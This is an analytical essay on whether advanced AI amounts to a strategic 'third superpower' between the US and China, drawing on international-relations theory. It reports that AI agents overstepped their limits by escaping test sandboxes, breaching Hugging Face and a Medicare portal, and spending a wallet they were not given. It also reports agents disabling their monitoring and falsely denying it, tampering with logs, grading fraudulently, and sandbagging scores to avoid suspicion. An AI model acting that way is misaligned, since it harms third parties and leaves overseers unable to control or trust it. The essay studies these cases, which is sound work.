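# AI as a third superpower: the argument for treating advanced AI as a strategic actor between the United States and China

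## What it means to call AI a third superpower

The third-power claim is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a leading power in its own right, alongside the United States and China. People who make this claim usually add that if such a power exists, or soon will, Washington and Beijing share more interests against it than they have against each other. Both claims depend on what "AI" means, and writers on this subject use the term in at least four different ways.

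### Superpowers and polarity

A superpower is a state able to project decisive military, economic and political power across the world. During the Cold War there were two, the United States and the Soviet Union. Polarity is the number of leading powers in the international system. A system with one is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with more multipolar. The political scientist Ian Bremmer says in *Who runs the world?*, the text of a 2023 talk, that people over 45 grew up in a bipolar world, where nearly every other country had to align its politics, economy and security with one side or the other. People under 45, he says, came of age after the Soviet collapse, when the United States was the only superpower left.

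China's status as the second superpower is less settled than the phrase "third superpower" implies. GZERO Media, Bremmer's outlet, says the United States is the only country that can send troops and equipment everywhere in the world, and that the economic order has no single leader. China therefore arguably still falls short of the military part of the definition, and a strict reader might object to the word "third" before even considering AI.

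The case for counting two superpowers is stronger within AI itself. Adam Segal calls the AI world bipolar in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. By the count he uses, the United States had forty notable AI models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. By May 2025, the United States and China had about nine-tenths of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters. Those numbers are old for this field, but more recent accounts give a similar picture. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, dominate the leading models and the infrastructure behind them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the premise that no middle power can by itself match either country's AI. Aditya Vashistha still used the word "bipolar" in November 2026, in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*.

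The term "bipolar" obscures a large gap between the United States and China. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks 3rd in AI Competitiveness* (2026) reports Stanford University index scores of 78.6 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India. On that scale, India is much closer to China than China is to the United States. However, the index covers overall competitiveness, and the argument about superpowers depends mostly on the best models.

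### Frontier AI, agents, superintelligence and loss of control

Frontier AI is the field's term for the most capable AI models at a given time. A frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one now. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by choosing and taking actions with software tools. An agent might work for hours reading a codebase, running tests and changing files, whereas a plain chatbot stops after answering a question.

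Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary slightly. Segal describes a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields, and the columnist Thomas Friedman, in *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, adds the ability to get smarter without human help. That ability matters for the third-power claim because a system that improves itself would depend less on the people who built it. Many of the same writers also use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a less capable system, one that can do most of the tasks people do.

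Loss of control is a condition in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. It does not require a machine rebellion. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares the danger from AI agents to NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that ran out of control and eventually rebounded on Russia. NotPetya was malicious software that copied itself from machine to machine, and it escaped its creators' control without having aims or making plans. Evidence that people could lose control of an AI system therefore does not by itself show that the system is a power.

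### Four claims in one phrase

A superpower is by definition a state, so AI, which has no territory, population or government, cannot literally be one. People who call AI a third superpower presumably keep the rest of the definition, decisive power across the world, and drop the requirement of statehood. They differ on what they put in place of the state.

On the actor reading, the third superpower is the AI systems themselves, which are, or will become, a strategic actor. A strategic actor has aims, chooses actions based on what it expects others to do, and can carry them out. TIME's 2025 article *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that some scientists fear the United States and China could both lose the race to AGI, and that the victor would be "rogue AI itself".

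In the company reading, the new power is the handful of firms that build frontier AI, and its aims are the human aims of their executives and shareholders. Segal calls the leading laboratories "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right" and gives the example of a firm that cuts off a weaker state's access to its models in a dispute over taxes.

The danger reading does not attribute aims to AI. It holds that AI threatens both countries and that neither can deal with it alone, but it does not treat AI as a party they could negotiate with. The pathogen comparison in Y. Tony Yang's *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026) fits this reading well, because a virus can kill millions of people without having any aims.

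One reading treats AI as an instrument, so the strategic actors are still states. A government owns or controls the AI, and having enough of it makes a state a superpower or makes an existing superpower much stronger. In *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The Straits Times, 2026), Ross Douthat considers a world whose economies run on models that American companies make and American officials regulate. In that world, the US government would hold the "on-off switch".

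The readings are compatible because they describe different risks. An AI company could be a power today, and its systems could become one later. The main reason to distinguish them is that they support different policies. If AI is an instrument, the United States and China have a reason to compete harder. CNAS drew that conclusion in 2025, when it judged the prospects for cooperation poor and urged Washington to seek decisive technical superiority. The third-power claim implies that the two countries have a common interest, but if AI is an instrument, that interest is absent or has to come from somewhere else.

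The danger reading gives the two states a common interest without assuming anything about what AI systems want. *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argues that the risks of AI are "inherently shared by all humanity" and that no single country can resolve them. This shared risk is already most of the case for cooperation. Anyone who adds that AI is a power with its own aims has to show both that this is true and that it changes what the two states should do. That added claim is the actor reading, which is the third-power claim in the strict sense, and the rest of the discussion tests it against the company, danger and instrument readings.

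Writers often move from one reading to another, sometimes for good reasons. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, shows how the instrument reading can turn into the actor reading. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard replies that a lead in models would settle the rivalry only if AI outweighed manufacturing, energy, alliances, logistics and every other source of national strength, and then asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control a technology that powerful. This is a fair question, but it doesn't prove the actor reading, because a government could also lose control of the technology to a company, to a rival's spies or by accident. Still, it is a good reason for people who expect AI to be decisive to be less sure that it will obey.

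### Where the phrase comes from

There is no clear first use of "third superpower" for AI itself, though an early one may appear in a blog post or speech. The closest formulations come from two lines of thought, one about superpowers and one about machines with aims, which had little to do with each other until recently.

The older phrase "AI superpowers", from the title of a 2018 book by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google in China, refers to the United States and China. Clay Chandler (2018), in *How China’s Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, summarised Lee's thesis that within a decade China would overtake the United States in AI, and that the two would face each other as AI superpowers, with smaller countries forced into rival technological blocs. Lee thought that the age of brilliant discoveries in AI was giving way to an age of implementation, in which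 competent engineers and vast amounts of data would matter most, and China had more data. Other nations would be "left to pick up the scraps". In Lee's phrase, the superpower is the country that leads in AI, not the AI itself, just as a naval power is a country with a strong navy.

"AI superpower" still normally means a country. A table from Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, lists the United States and China as "AI superpowers" and the other countries as middle powers. In this sense, a third AI superpower would be a country such as India.

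Bremmer came closer to treating something other than a country as a superpower. Bremmer (2021), in *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, introduced the word "technopolar" for a world in which big technology companies are themselves geopolitical actors. Bremmer (2023), in *The next global superpower isn't who you think*, a talk with more than eleven million views, named technology as the next superpower, rather than the United States, China or any other country. The actors in the 2021 argument are the companies, however, which makes this different from the claim that AI is itself a third power. Bremmer also said "We don't have superpowers anymore" when introducing the talk, so Bremmer was not really adding a third superpower to an existing two.

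The best-known statement of the instrument reading is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays on the race to superintelligence by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", he writes that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and asks whether democracies or China will have it. He also asks whether humanity will avoid destroying itself along the way, so the danger reading is present but secondary.

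The actor reading entered this discussion through worries about machines that slip out of human control. One example is the line in TIME about rogue AI winning the race. Another is Friedman's 2025 column, which relied heavily on Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft. Mundie predicted that people would find they had created "a new species", the superintelligent machine. Friedman wrote of "three parties in this marriage", meaning God, human beings and AI, not America, China and AI. The same column calls the United States and China "the two AI superpowers", in Lee's sense, and does not describe AI as a third.

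Friedman and Mundie returned to the subject in *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (The New York Times, 2026), which compares the threat from AI to the one the Soviet Union once posed to both countries. The wording is inconsistent. Friedman calls AI a "species", which suggests an actor, while Mundie says that the common problem is "not another country; it's a technology", which suggests a danger. Their immediate worry is that terrorists and criminals will use AI agents to attack power grids, a version of the instrument reading with small groups in place of governments. Friedman also wants the two governments, which he thinks cannot manage alone, to work with seven AI companies. The column contains all four readings, and a reader could easily be convinced of the actor reading by evidence for the other three.

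In October 2026, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, historian Niall Ferguson and Oxford doctoral candidate Lisa Klaassen argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the term "AI superpowers" no longer captures the reach of the United States and China. They wrote that the two states are building AI empires, in which other countries come to depend on them for advanced AI even without an alliance or the use of force. Chinese readers could find the essay in Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), with an introduction that objects to the word "empire" for China as ideologically biased. The essay describes a wider reach for the two existing powers and does not add a third, so it too treats AI as an instrument of states. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* likewise asks how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI arrives.

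The most striking statement in favor of treating AI as an actor came from China in November, when the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in AI's abilities. AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, the journal said, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down. Still, treating AI as an actor depends on the premise that it can have goals of its own, and here that premise appears in a publication that Chinese officials read.

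### AI and the rivalry in December 2026

Superintelligence remains hypothetical. Segal reports that many leaders of frontier laboratories expect it within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with size, data and computing power, while other researchers are more sceptical. AI agents already exist and pose a security problem. In spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI at first held back new models because they were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In China, jacquesthibs found company leaders talking openly about AI that improves itself, and the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression was that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously, but superintelligence much less so.

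The two governments remain rivals but have started to talk. In September, each saw the other as the problem, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

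## What would make an AI system a strategic actor

States are the standard example of a strategic actor, but it isn't obvious why they qualify, because a state consists of millions of people who want different things. Political theorists and philosophers have worked on this question for decades, and their answers give a standard for judging AI systems that doesn't depend on hopes or fears about AI.

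### What theorists require of an actor

Kenneth Waltz treated states as the units of the international system in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding book of neorealism. He considered a state sovereign if it decides for itself how to handle its problems, even when stronger neighbours leave it few good choices. He assumed that every state wants at least to survive, and he ranked states by their capabilities: population and territory, resources, economic and military strength, and political stability and competence. Waltz knew that companies and other organisations also act across borders, but he left them out because he thought the largest actors determine the structure of a system, much as a few big firms determine the structure of a market. He allowed that the theory would have to change if non-state actors came to rival the great powers. His theory therefore doesn't exclude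 an AI system in principle, but the system would have to match a great power.

Alexander Wendt argued in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) that states are real actors with beliefs and interests, and that "the state wants" is more than shorthand for what some officials want. He said that states have interests in survival, autonomy, economic well-being and collective self-esteem. In a 2004 article on the state as a person, he defended the view that states are purposive systems but was more tentative about whether they could be conscious. This distinction is useful for the AI debate because someone who doubts that an AI system feels anything can still ask whether it has aims.

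Christian List and Philip Pettit set a lower bar for agency in *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as something that represents how things are, has motivations about how things should be, and can act on both. A small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright meets their definition. Groups can meet it too, but majority voting can lead them to contradict themselves. Suppose a committee of three will approve a project if, and only if, it is both affordable and safe. The first member thinks it is both, the second thinks it is affordable but unsafe, and the third thinks it is safe but unaffordable. If the committee follows the majority on every question, it will judge the project affordable and safe but still reject it. To act as one agent, it needs a procedure that sometimes overrules the majority on a particular question.

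In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. The strategy works well on a chess program and trivially on a thermostat, but it adds nothing to what we already know about a lectern. Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in rich detail, and that no further hidden fact is needed.

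Actor-network theory, which the sociologists Bruno Latour and Michel Callon helped to develop, has the weakest requirement. It counts anything that affects the course of events as an actor, including a speed bump that makes drivers slow down. AI has been an actor in this sense for years, but so have shipping containers, so meeting this requirement doesn't give Washington and Beijing a reason to unite against AI. The third-power claim needs a stricter requirement.

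### Five tests

Put together, the stronger theories suggest five tests for an AI system.

1. Lasting aims. The system pursues some outcome across different settings and keeps pursuing it after the current task ends. List and Pettit's robot has an aim, but a state that forgot its interests every evening would be nobody's rival.
2. Planning that takes others' reactions into account. The system chooses what to do partly by working out how other parties will respond. This is what the word "strategic" adds to "actor".
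3. Means of its own. The system has money, computing power, access or force that others cannot easily take away. These are Waltz's capabilities.
4. Independence from its makers. The system settles for itself how to deal with its problems, and its developers cannot simply correct it or switch it off. This is the AI version of sovereignty, and a system that passes while acting against people's wishes is a case of loss of control.
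5. Enough unity to bargain, promise and be deterred. Another party can make the system an offer or a threat, it can respond, and its parts will stick to the response.

All five criteria are matters of degree, and things that are not strategic actors can meet some of them. A virus is independent, which satisfies the fourth, but it fails the rest. A puppet government has aims, plans and a chain of command but is not independent. Even states don't meet the criteria perfectly, since ministries feud and governments break their word. It is reasonable to require an AI system to meet them about as well as a functioning state does.

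Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research institution, used a looser standard in a 2025 paper that lists artificial entities with agency among five national security problems raised by AGI. Mitre (2025) presented the list to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony that drew on the joint paper. The first problem is a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's defences in one strike. The second is a broad shift in the balance of power as militaries adopt AGI, and the third is AI that teaches non-experts to make dangerous weapons. The fourth is AGI with enough autonomy and agency to count as "an independent actor on the global stage". The fifth is instability caused by the race to develop AGI.

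Only the fourth of these matches the reading of the third-power claim in which AI is itself an actor. A government could take the other four seriously while treating AI purely as an instrument or a danger. The fourth also covers only part of what a superpower would need. Mitre gives the example of an AI, skilled at programming, that can "break out of the box" and act across cyberspace. That would be strong evidence of independence, but little evidence of whether the system had lasting means or whether anyone could make a deal with it.

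### The 2026 incidents and the question of aims

Much of the recent evidence comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking skill, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped their isolated computers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents did this mainly to cheat, by looking for the answers to test problems. Some of the problems may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed during the incident were among those 198.

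Another episode came out in September. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first six reports under it. By October 16 the total had reached 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The 19 incidents date from January to October 6. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

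Incidents like these have at least three possible explanations. The agent may have had an aim of its own, misunderstood what it was allowed to do, or pursued its assigned task well past the point where a sensible person would have stopped. Only the first explanation counts towards the test of lasting aims.

Over-persistence fits most of the cases that Forlini describes in detail. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In its written reasoning, it questioned several times whether this was ethical, then went ahead. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned", and spent from it to complete a task. Both agents took what their task required, and neither case suggests that the agent had any use for the data or money afterwards.

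In the October 6 case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. Over-persistence explains this less well, because the model's task was to grade honestly. The grader may have learned that a certain kind of report earns approval, which would connect the case to the research on reward-seeking below, but the published summary doesn't give enough detail to tell.

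The Medicare breach is the best documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost a hundred pages of messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and ordered an urgent review.

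The last item in OpenAI's account, the lack of ongoing access, is the most informative about the agent's aims. An intruder with long-term plans would normally want a way back in. This agent apparently took what its task required and left, which looks like excessive persistence in pursuing someone else's goal. However, the finding comes from the company responsible, in a review done well after the event.

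In October OpenAI reported two cases that look more worrying because agents had weakened the systems that monitor them (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent, while doing a repair, turned off automatic alerts to the security team because it thought an earlier instruction about not sending messages justified this. Another, while moving a program to a new setting, removed its monitoring to match a reference version and then told the user it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

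OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". It has not decided between overzealous instruction-following and a tendency to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The article adds that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. In the first case, the agent could easily have misunderstood the scope of an instruction. The false denial in the second is harder to excuse. It might be a lie, or the agent might have misreported its own work, as models often do. To distinguish error from a tendency to evade monitoring, someone would have to check whether agents remove monitors more often than they remove other components of similar size and inconvenience. OpenAI says it is building tests for such a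 tendency.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz treats models that get round their restrictions to finish a task as showing early forms of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to seek the same intermediate things, such as access, resources and freedom from interference. If he is right, it is no reassurance that a model was only trying to finish its task, because almost any task pursued hard enough will lead to the same conflicts. This is a good argument for taking the incidents seriously, but it doesn't establish that the models have a lasting aim, because an agent that seeks access only until its task is done has no long-term interest for a government to negotiate over.

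The Hugging Face incident comes closest to showing an AI system with a deep aim of its own. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Their aim had shifted from passing a test to strengthening a collective, though no human had decided it should. The shift lasted for days, and nobody knows whether it would have lasted longer. But OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT. A deep aim should survive a change of instructions better than that, so this result is evidence against one, unless the model behaved well only where it expected scrutiny.

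All of these cases share a selection problem. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database that grades cases by how far the agent overreached and deceived, leaves out tests designed to elicit bad behaviour and relies mostly on public reports. It warns that companies may have failed to catch or report much more severe incidents. An agent that had a lasting aim and could hide it would be among those they failed to catch.

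### The reward-seeking study

Experiments on models' goals provide more controlled evidence. Developers train AI agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader will reward. These are usually impossible to tell apart, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

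Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer the opposite style. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what people and graders prefer but not how AI models behave, so the model had no example to imitate.

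If $f$ is a feature of the code, such as double quotation marks, and $R$ is the share of the model's answers that have it, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}).$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To compare results across tasks, Højmark and colleagues express both rates as log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, because a rate of 95% has little room to rise. They first tried the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right party each time.

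They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. In contests that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, the gap didn't change or changed comparatively little.

The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a separate experiment, training an open-weight model to cheat on tests raised its average shift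 towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

Error is a poor explanation, since the late model's written reasoning often makes the choice explicit. Over-persistence doesn't explain it either, because the task was the same in both conditions and only the model's belief about the grader differed. By Dennett's standard, the model has something like an aim, because you can predict what it will do by assuming that it wants the grader's approval. This is the best evidence so far that training can produce an unintended aim that extends across many tasks.

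Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot show why a model seeks the grader's approval, and the reason determines whether this is the kind of aim a strategic actor has. A model might want approval as an end in itself. It would then have no particular plan once nobody was grading it, and its behaviour would become hard to predict but not necessarily ambitious. Or it might want approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. That would be a long-term strategy, but it would look the same in this experiment. The results also concern unreleased versions of a 2025 model on coding tasks, and the researchers treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given setting, not as a fixed trait. Their finding fits the explanation of the Hugging Face incident that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed in a September essay. Forlini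 quotes him as saying that when a scoring program misses the cheating and rewards it anyway, "such cheats become more likely next time".

### Planning around others' reactions

AI systems do much better on the second test. The agents in the July incident divided up the work, offered their expertise in exchange for help, and asked each other to wait while one of them prepared the next step. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on an inquiry that included a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the inquiry, within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the whole set of problems, and they then spent several days on coordinated efforts to make the scoring program accept the cheats, including attempts to tamper with logs. In doing so, they acted on their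 expectations of how someone else would judge them.

Højmark and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model had obtained the correct answers to a problem but deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is a very clear case of strategic reasoning, since the model considered what an observer would see, what the observer would conclude, and how to prevent that conclusion.

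The forecasts can also be badly wrong. Most of the agents in July already had the right answer to their problem. They had read a public description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and OpenAI notes that this effort did not improve their scores. Governments misjudge each other in the same way, so the mistake doesn't disqualify the agents. A better reason for caution is that the agents anticipated the reactions of graders, users and security staff over hours or days, which doesn't show that a system can anticipate how a rival government would respond over years.

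### Means and independence

The agents in these incidents had almost no resources of their own. They used computing power that OpenAI was paying for, credentials that belonged to other people and, in one case, somebody else's cryptocurrency. Tests of hacking skill measure how easily a system could acquire more resources, but not whether it could keep them. During the July incident, the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI and to several parts of Hugging Face's systems, but lost it when people noticed.

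OpenAI's response is the main evidence on the fourth test. After an alert on July 19, it stopped the test runs, quarantined the model mainly responsible, and later paused some of its training. A system that another party can quarantine is not sovereign in Waltz's sense. OpenAI also says the monitoring it now uses would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

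But the developers could only stop what they had noticed. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents using an improvised message board in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not grasp what it meant. In early July the company repaired the affected system, which incidentally erased the board, and the agents had rebuilt it by July 8. In the Medicare case, almost two months passed between the breach and the first internal record of it that Information Age could find. The agents were effectively unsupervised during those periods. However, an embezzling clerk can also go unnoticed for years without being a sovereign. Being unobserved does not meet the fourth test, which requires that the agents be unstoppable.

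An AI system that acts unobserved can still affect relations between states. Cory Alpert argued in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the Medicare breach raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems causing hostile acts without a political decision. This requires independence from governments, which is much less than independence from everyone. A country targeted by such an act might have no good way to distinguish it from a deliberate attack.

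### The unity problem

Even if one AI system passed the first four tests, it would not follow that "AI" as a whole is a power. Rival companies in at least two countries build the leading models, and each company runs a huge number of copies of many models. Industry transformed the balance of power in the nineteenth century, but it was not a single actor with which states could sign treaties. "AI" may likewise refer to many separate systems with no common will.

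Even the number of agents can be hard to determine. *How to Count AIs* (2026) opens with an imaginary agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to work on a computer network. These could count as one agent, because there is one model, as seventeen, because there are seventeen running copies, or as some number in between, depending on which copies share a goal. Counting is harder still because a developer can copy just the model, the model and its instructions, or the whole conversation so far. The copies' behavior may not settle the question, since two of them can act alike while pursuing different goals, or act differently while pursuing the same one.

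The usual reply is that copies of one model have far more in common than citizens or companies do. They come from the same training and share the same dispositions, so they may act together without ever having agreed to. There is something to this. Greenblatt puts the number of agents on the July message board at about 1,200, all in separate isolated computers, and they had not been assigned to work together. A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also joined in to a lesser extent. (Cooperation between models from rival companies would be stronger evidence of a common "AI" side, and the July incident contains none.)

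Yet copies of the same model behaved very differently in this incident. Some agents looked at the board, called the activity unethical and left. One group complained that others were blocking its work and ignoring requests to pause. OpenAI concluded that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Each agent's behavior depended on its task and what it had just read, as well as on the model it shared with the others.

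*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) analyses thousands of agents that met on a wiki and organised themselves without being asked to cooperate. Imitation explains almost all of this behaviour. The chance that an agent picked a given page, name or word was close to that option's share of what the agent could see. Some habits, such as how to capitalise words or write numbers, came from the model itself, and copying could not change them. The agents therefore did share some dispositions, but on many questions they had no collective preference and drifted towards whatever was already there.

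A group like that is as easy to redirect as it is to unite. Whoever writes on the wiki first can steer it without access to the models. Something similar happened in July, when an agent stopped because it thought an attack was unauthorised. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. A government could not put much trust in such a group's promises, because any newcomer could persuade it to break them.

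Deterring an actor requires threatening something it values, which is difficult with an AI system because deleting one copy of a model may not matter to the other copies. The models in the reward-seeking study respond strongly to what they expect a grader to reward, so in a sense they are very easy to deter. But the grader belongs to the company that trains them, and a system that its maker can control in this way does better on the fifth test only because it fails the fourth.

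None of this has to be permanent. States also consist of people who disagree, and they overcome it with constitutions, courts and chains of command, which serve as the overruling procedure that List and Pettit's committee needs. Copies of a model could develop something comparable, or a company could build it for them, and the division of labour in July was perhaps a crude beginning. The most likely candidate for a strategic actor is therefore a single family of models under some common direction. It would be far smaller than AI as a whole, and whether it counted as a superpower would depend on how much of the world's AI it controlled. When models share dispositions but have no common direction, the similarity is mainly a reason to expect many copies to fail in the same way at the same time, which supports the danger reading better than the actor reading.

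## How AI capability could become power, and who would hold it

For a family of models with a common aim to become a superpower, either the models or the people who own them would have to turn skill at intellectual work into wealth, weapons and influence, and then keep hold of them. How quickly that could happen can be partly calculated, and the calculation usually starts from a thought experiment.

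### The country of geniuses

Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) summarizes "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It defines the term as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for hours, days or weeks. The model has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computing resources used to train it can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together.

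Amodei then asks what the national security adviser of a major state should think if a country like this literally appeared in about 2027. It has 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, and can take ten cognitive actions for every one taken by other countries. He lists five worries. The country might be hostile and able to dominate the world militarily. If it followed instructions, terrorists could use its people as mercenaries. A dictator or rogue company that had built it could use it to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it could cause mass unemployment or radically concentrate wealth just by taking part in the world economy. The flood of new technology could also destabilise the world indirectly. He thinks a competent official might call it the most serious national security threat in a century.

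Only the first worry requires AI to have aims of its own. The worries about mercenaries and a dictator belong to the instrument reading (or the company reading, if the owner is a firm), and the last two belong to the danger reading. The image of a country makes these separate worries look like one adversary. Amodei says the analogy is imperfect because the geniuses' motives could be anything from obedient to alien. The analogy also assumes a government, which 50 million copies would not have unless somebody provided one. The copies would also have no territory and would depend on other people's buildings and electricity.

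If the country chose to take over the world, Amodei thinks it would have a fairly good chance of succeeding. The best counterargument he knows is that it has no physical presence. He replies that it could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars or design new ones, and that people already do a great deal for others they have never met. He is less pessimistic about whether it would choose to. He rejects the theory that training inevitably makes AI seek power, because in his experience models have many humanlike motivations and do not pursue one narrow goal. But he does expect unpredictable behaviour, some of it persistent and some of it destructive, and he thinks behaviour that is both would be dangerous even if AI does not inevitably seek power.

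### Copies, speed and the slow part of the work

The country's effective workforce is the product of two numbers. If $N$ copies each work at $v$ times human speed, they do as much thinking as $L$ people, where

$$L = N \times v.$$

With 50 million copies at ten times human speed, $L$ is 500 million, about three times the American labour force. But Amodei's essay allows a very wide range. A million copies at ten times human speed would equal 10 million people, roughly the workforce of the Netherlands, while 50 million copies at 100 times human speed would equal 5 billion. Copies also don't sleep, so each of these figures would be about four times higher when measured against people working a 40-hour week.

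These numbers are all upper limits. Extra copies can't fully substitute for speed, because if each step of a problem depends on the one before, ten workers can't do in one day the reasoning that takes one worker ten days. A lot of work isn't thinking, and Amodei allows that his geniuses may have to wait for the physical world or other software to respond.

Computer engineers use a formula for this, Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes a year, and AI speeds up a share $s$ of the work $k$ times while the rest takes as long as before. The project now takes $(1-s)+s/k$ years, so the overall speed-up is

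$$S = \frac{1}{(1-s)+\frac{s}{k}}.$$

If AI does 90% of the work in a one-year project 100 times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the project takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 years, or about 40 days. That is a speed-up of about 9 times, and even infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 10 times.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
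|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI does 90% of an organisation's work at ten times the speed, extending it to 99% of the work gains exactly as much as making it ten times faster. Either change makes the organisation about 9.2 times as fast as it was without AI, so the last few human or physical steps greatly affect its overall speed.

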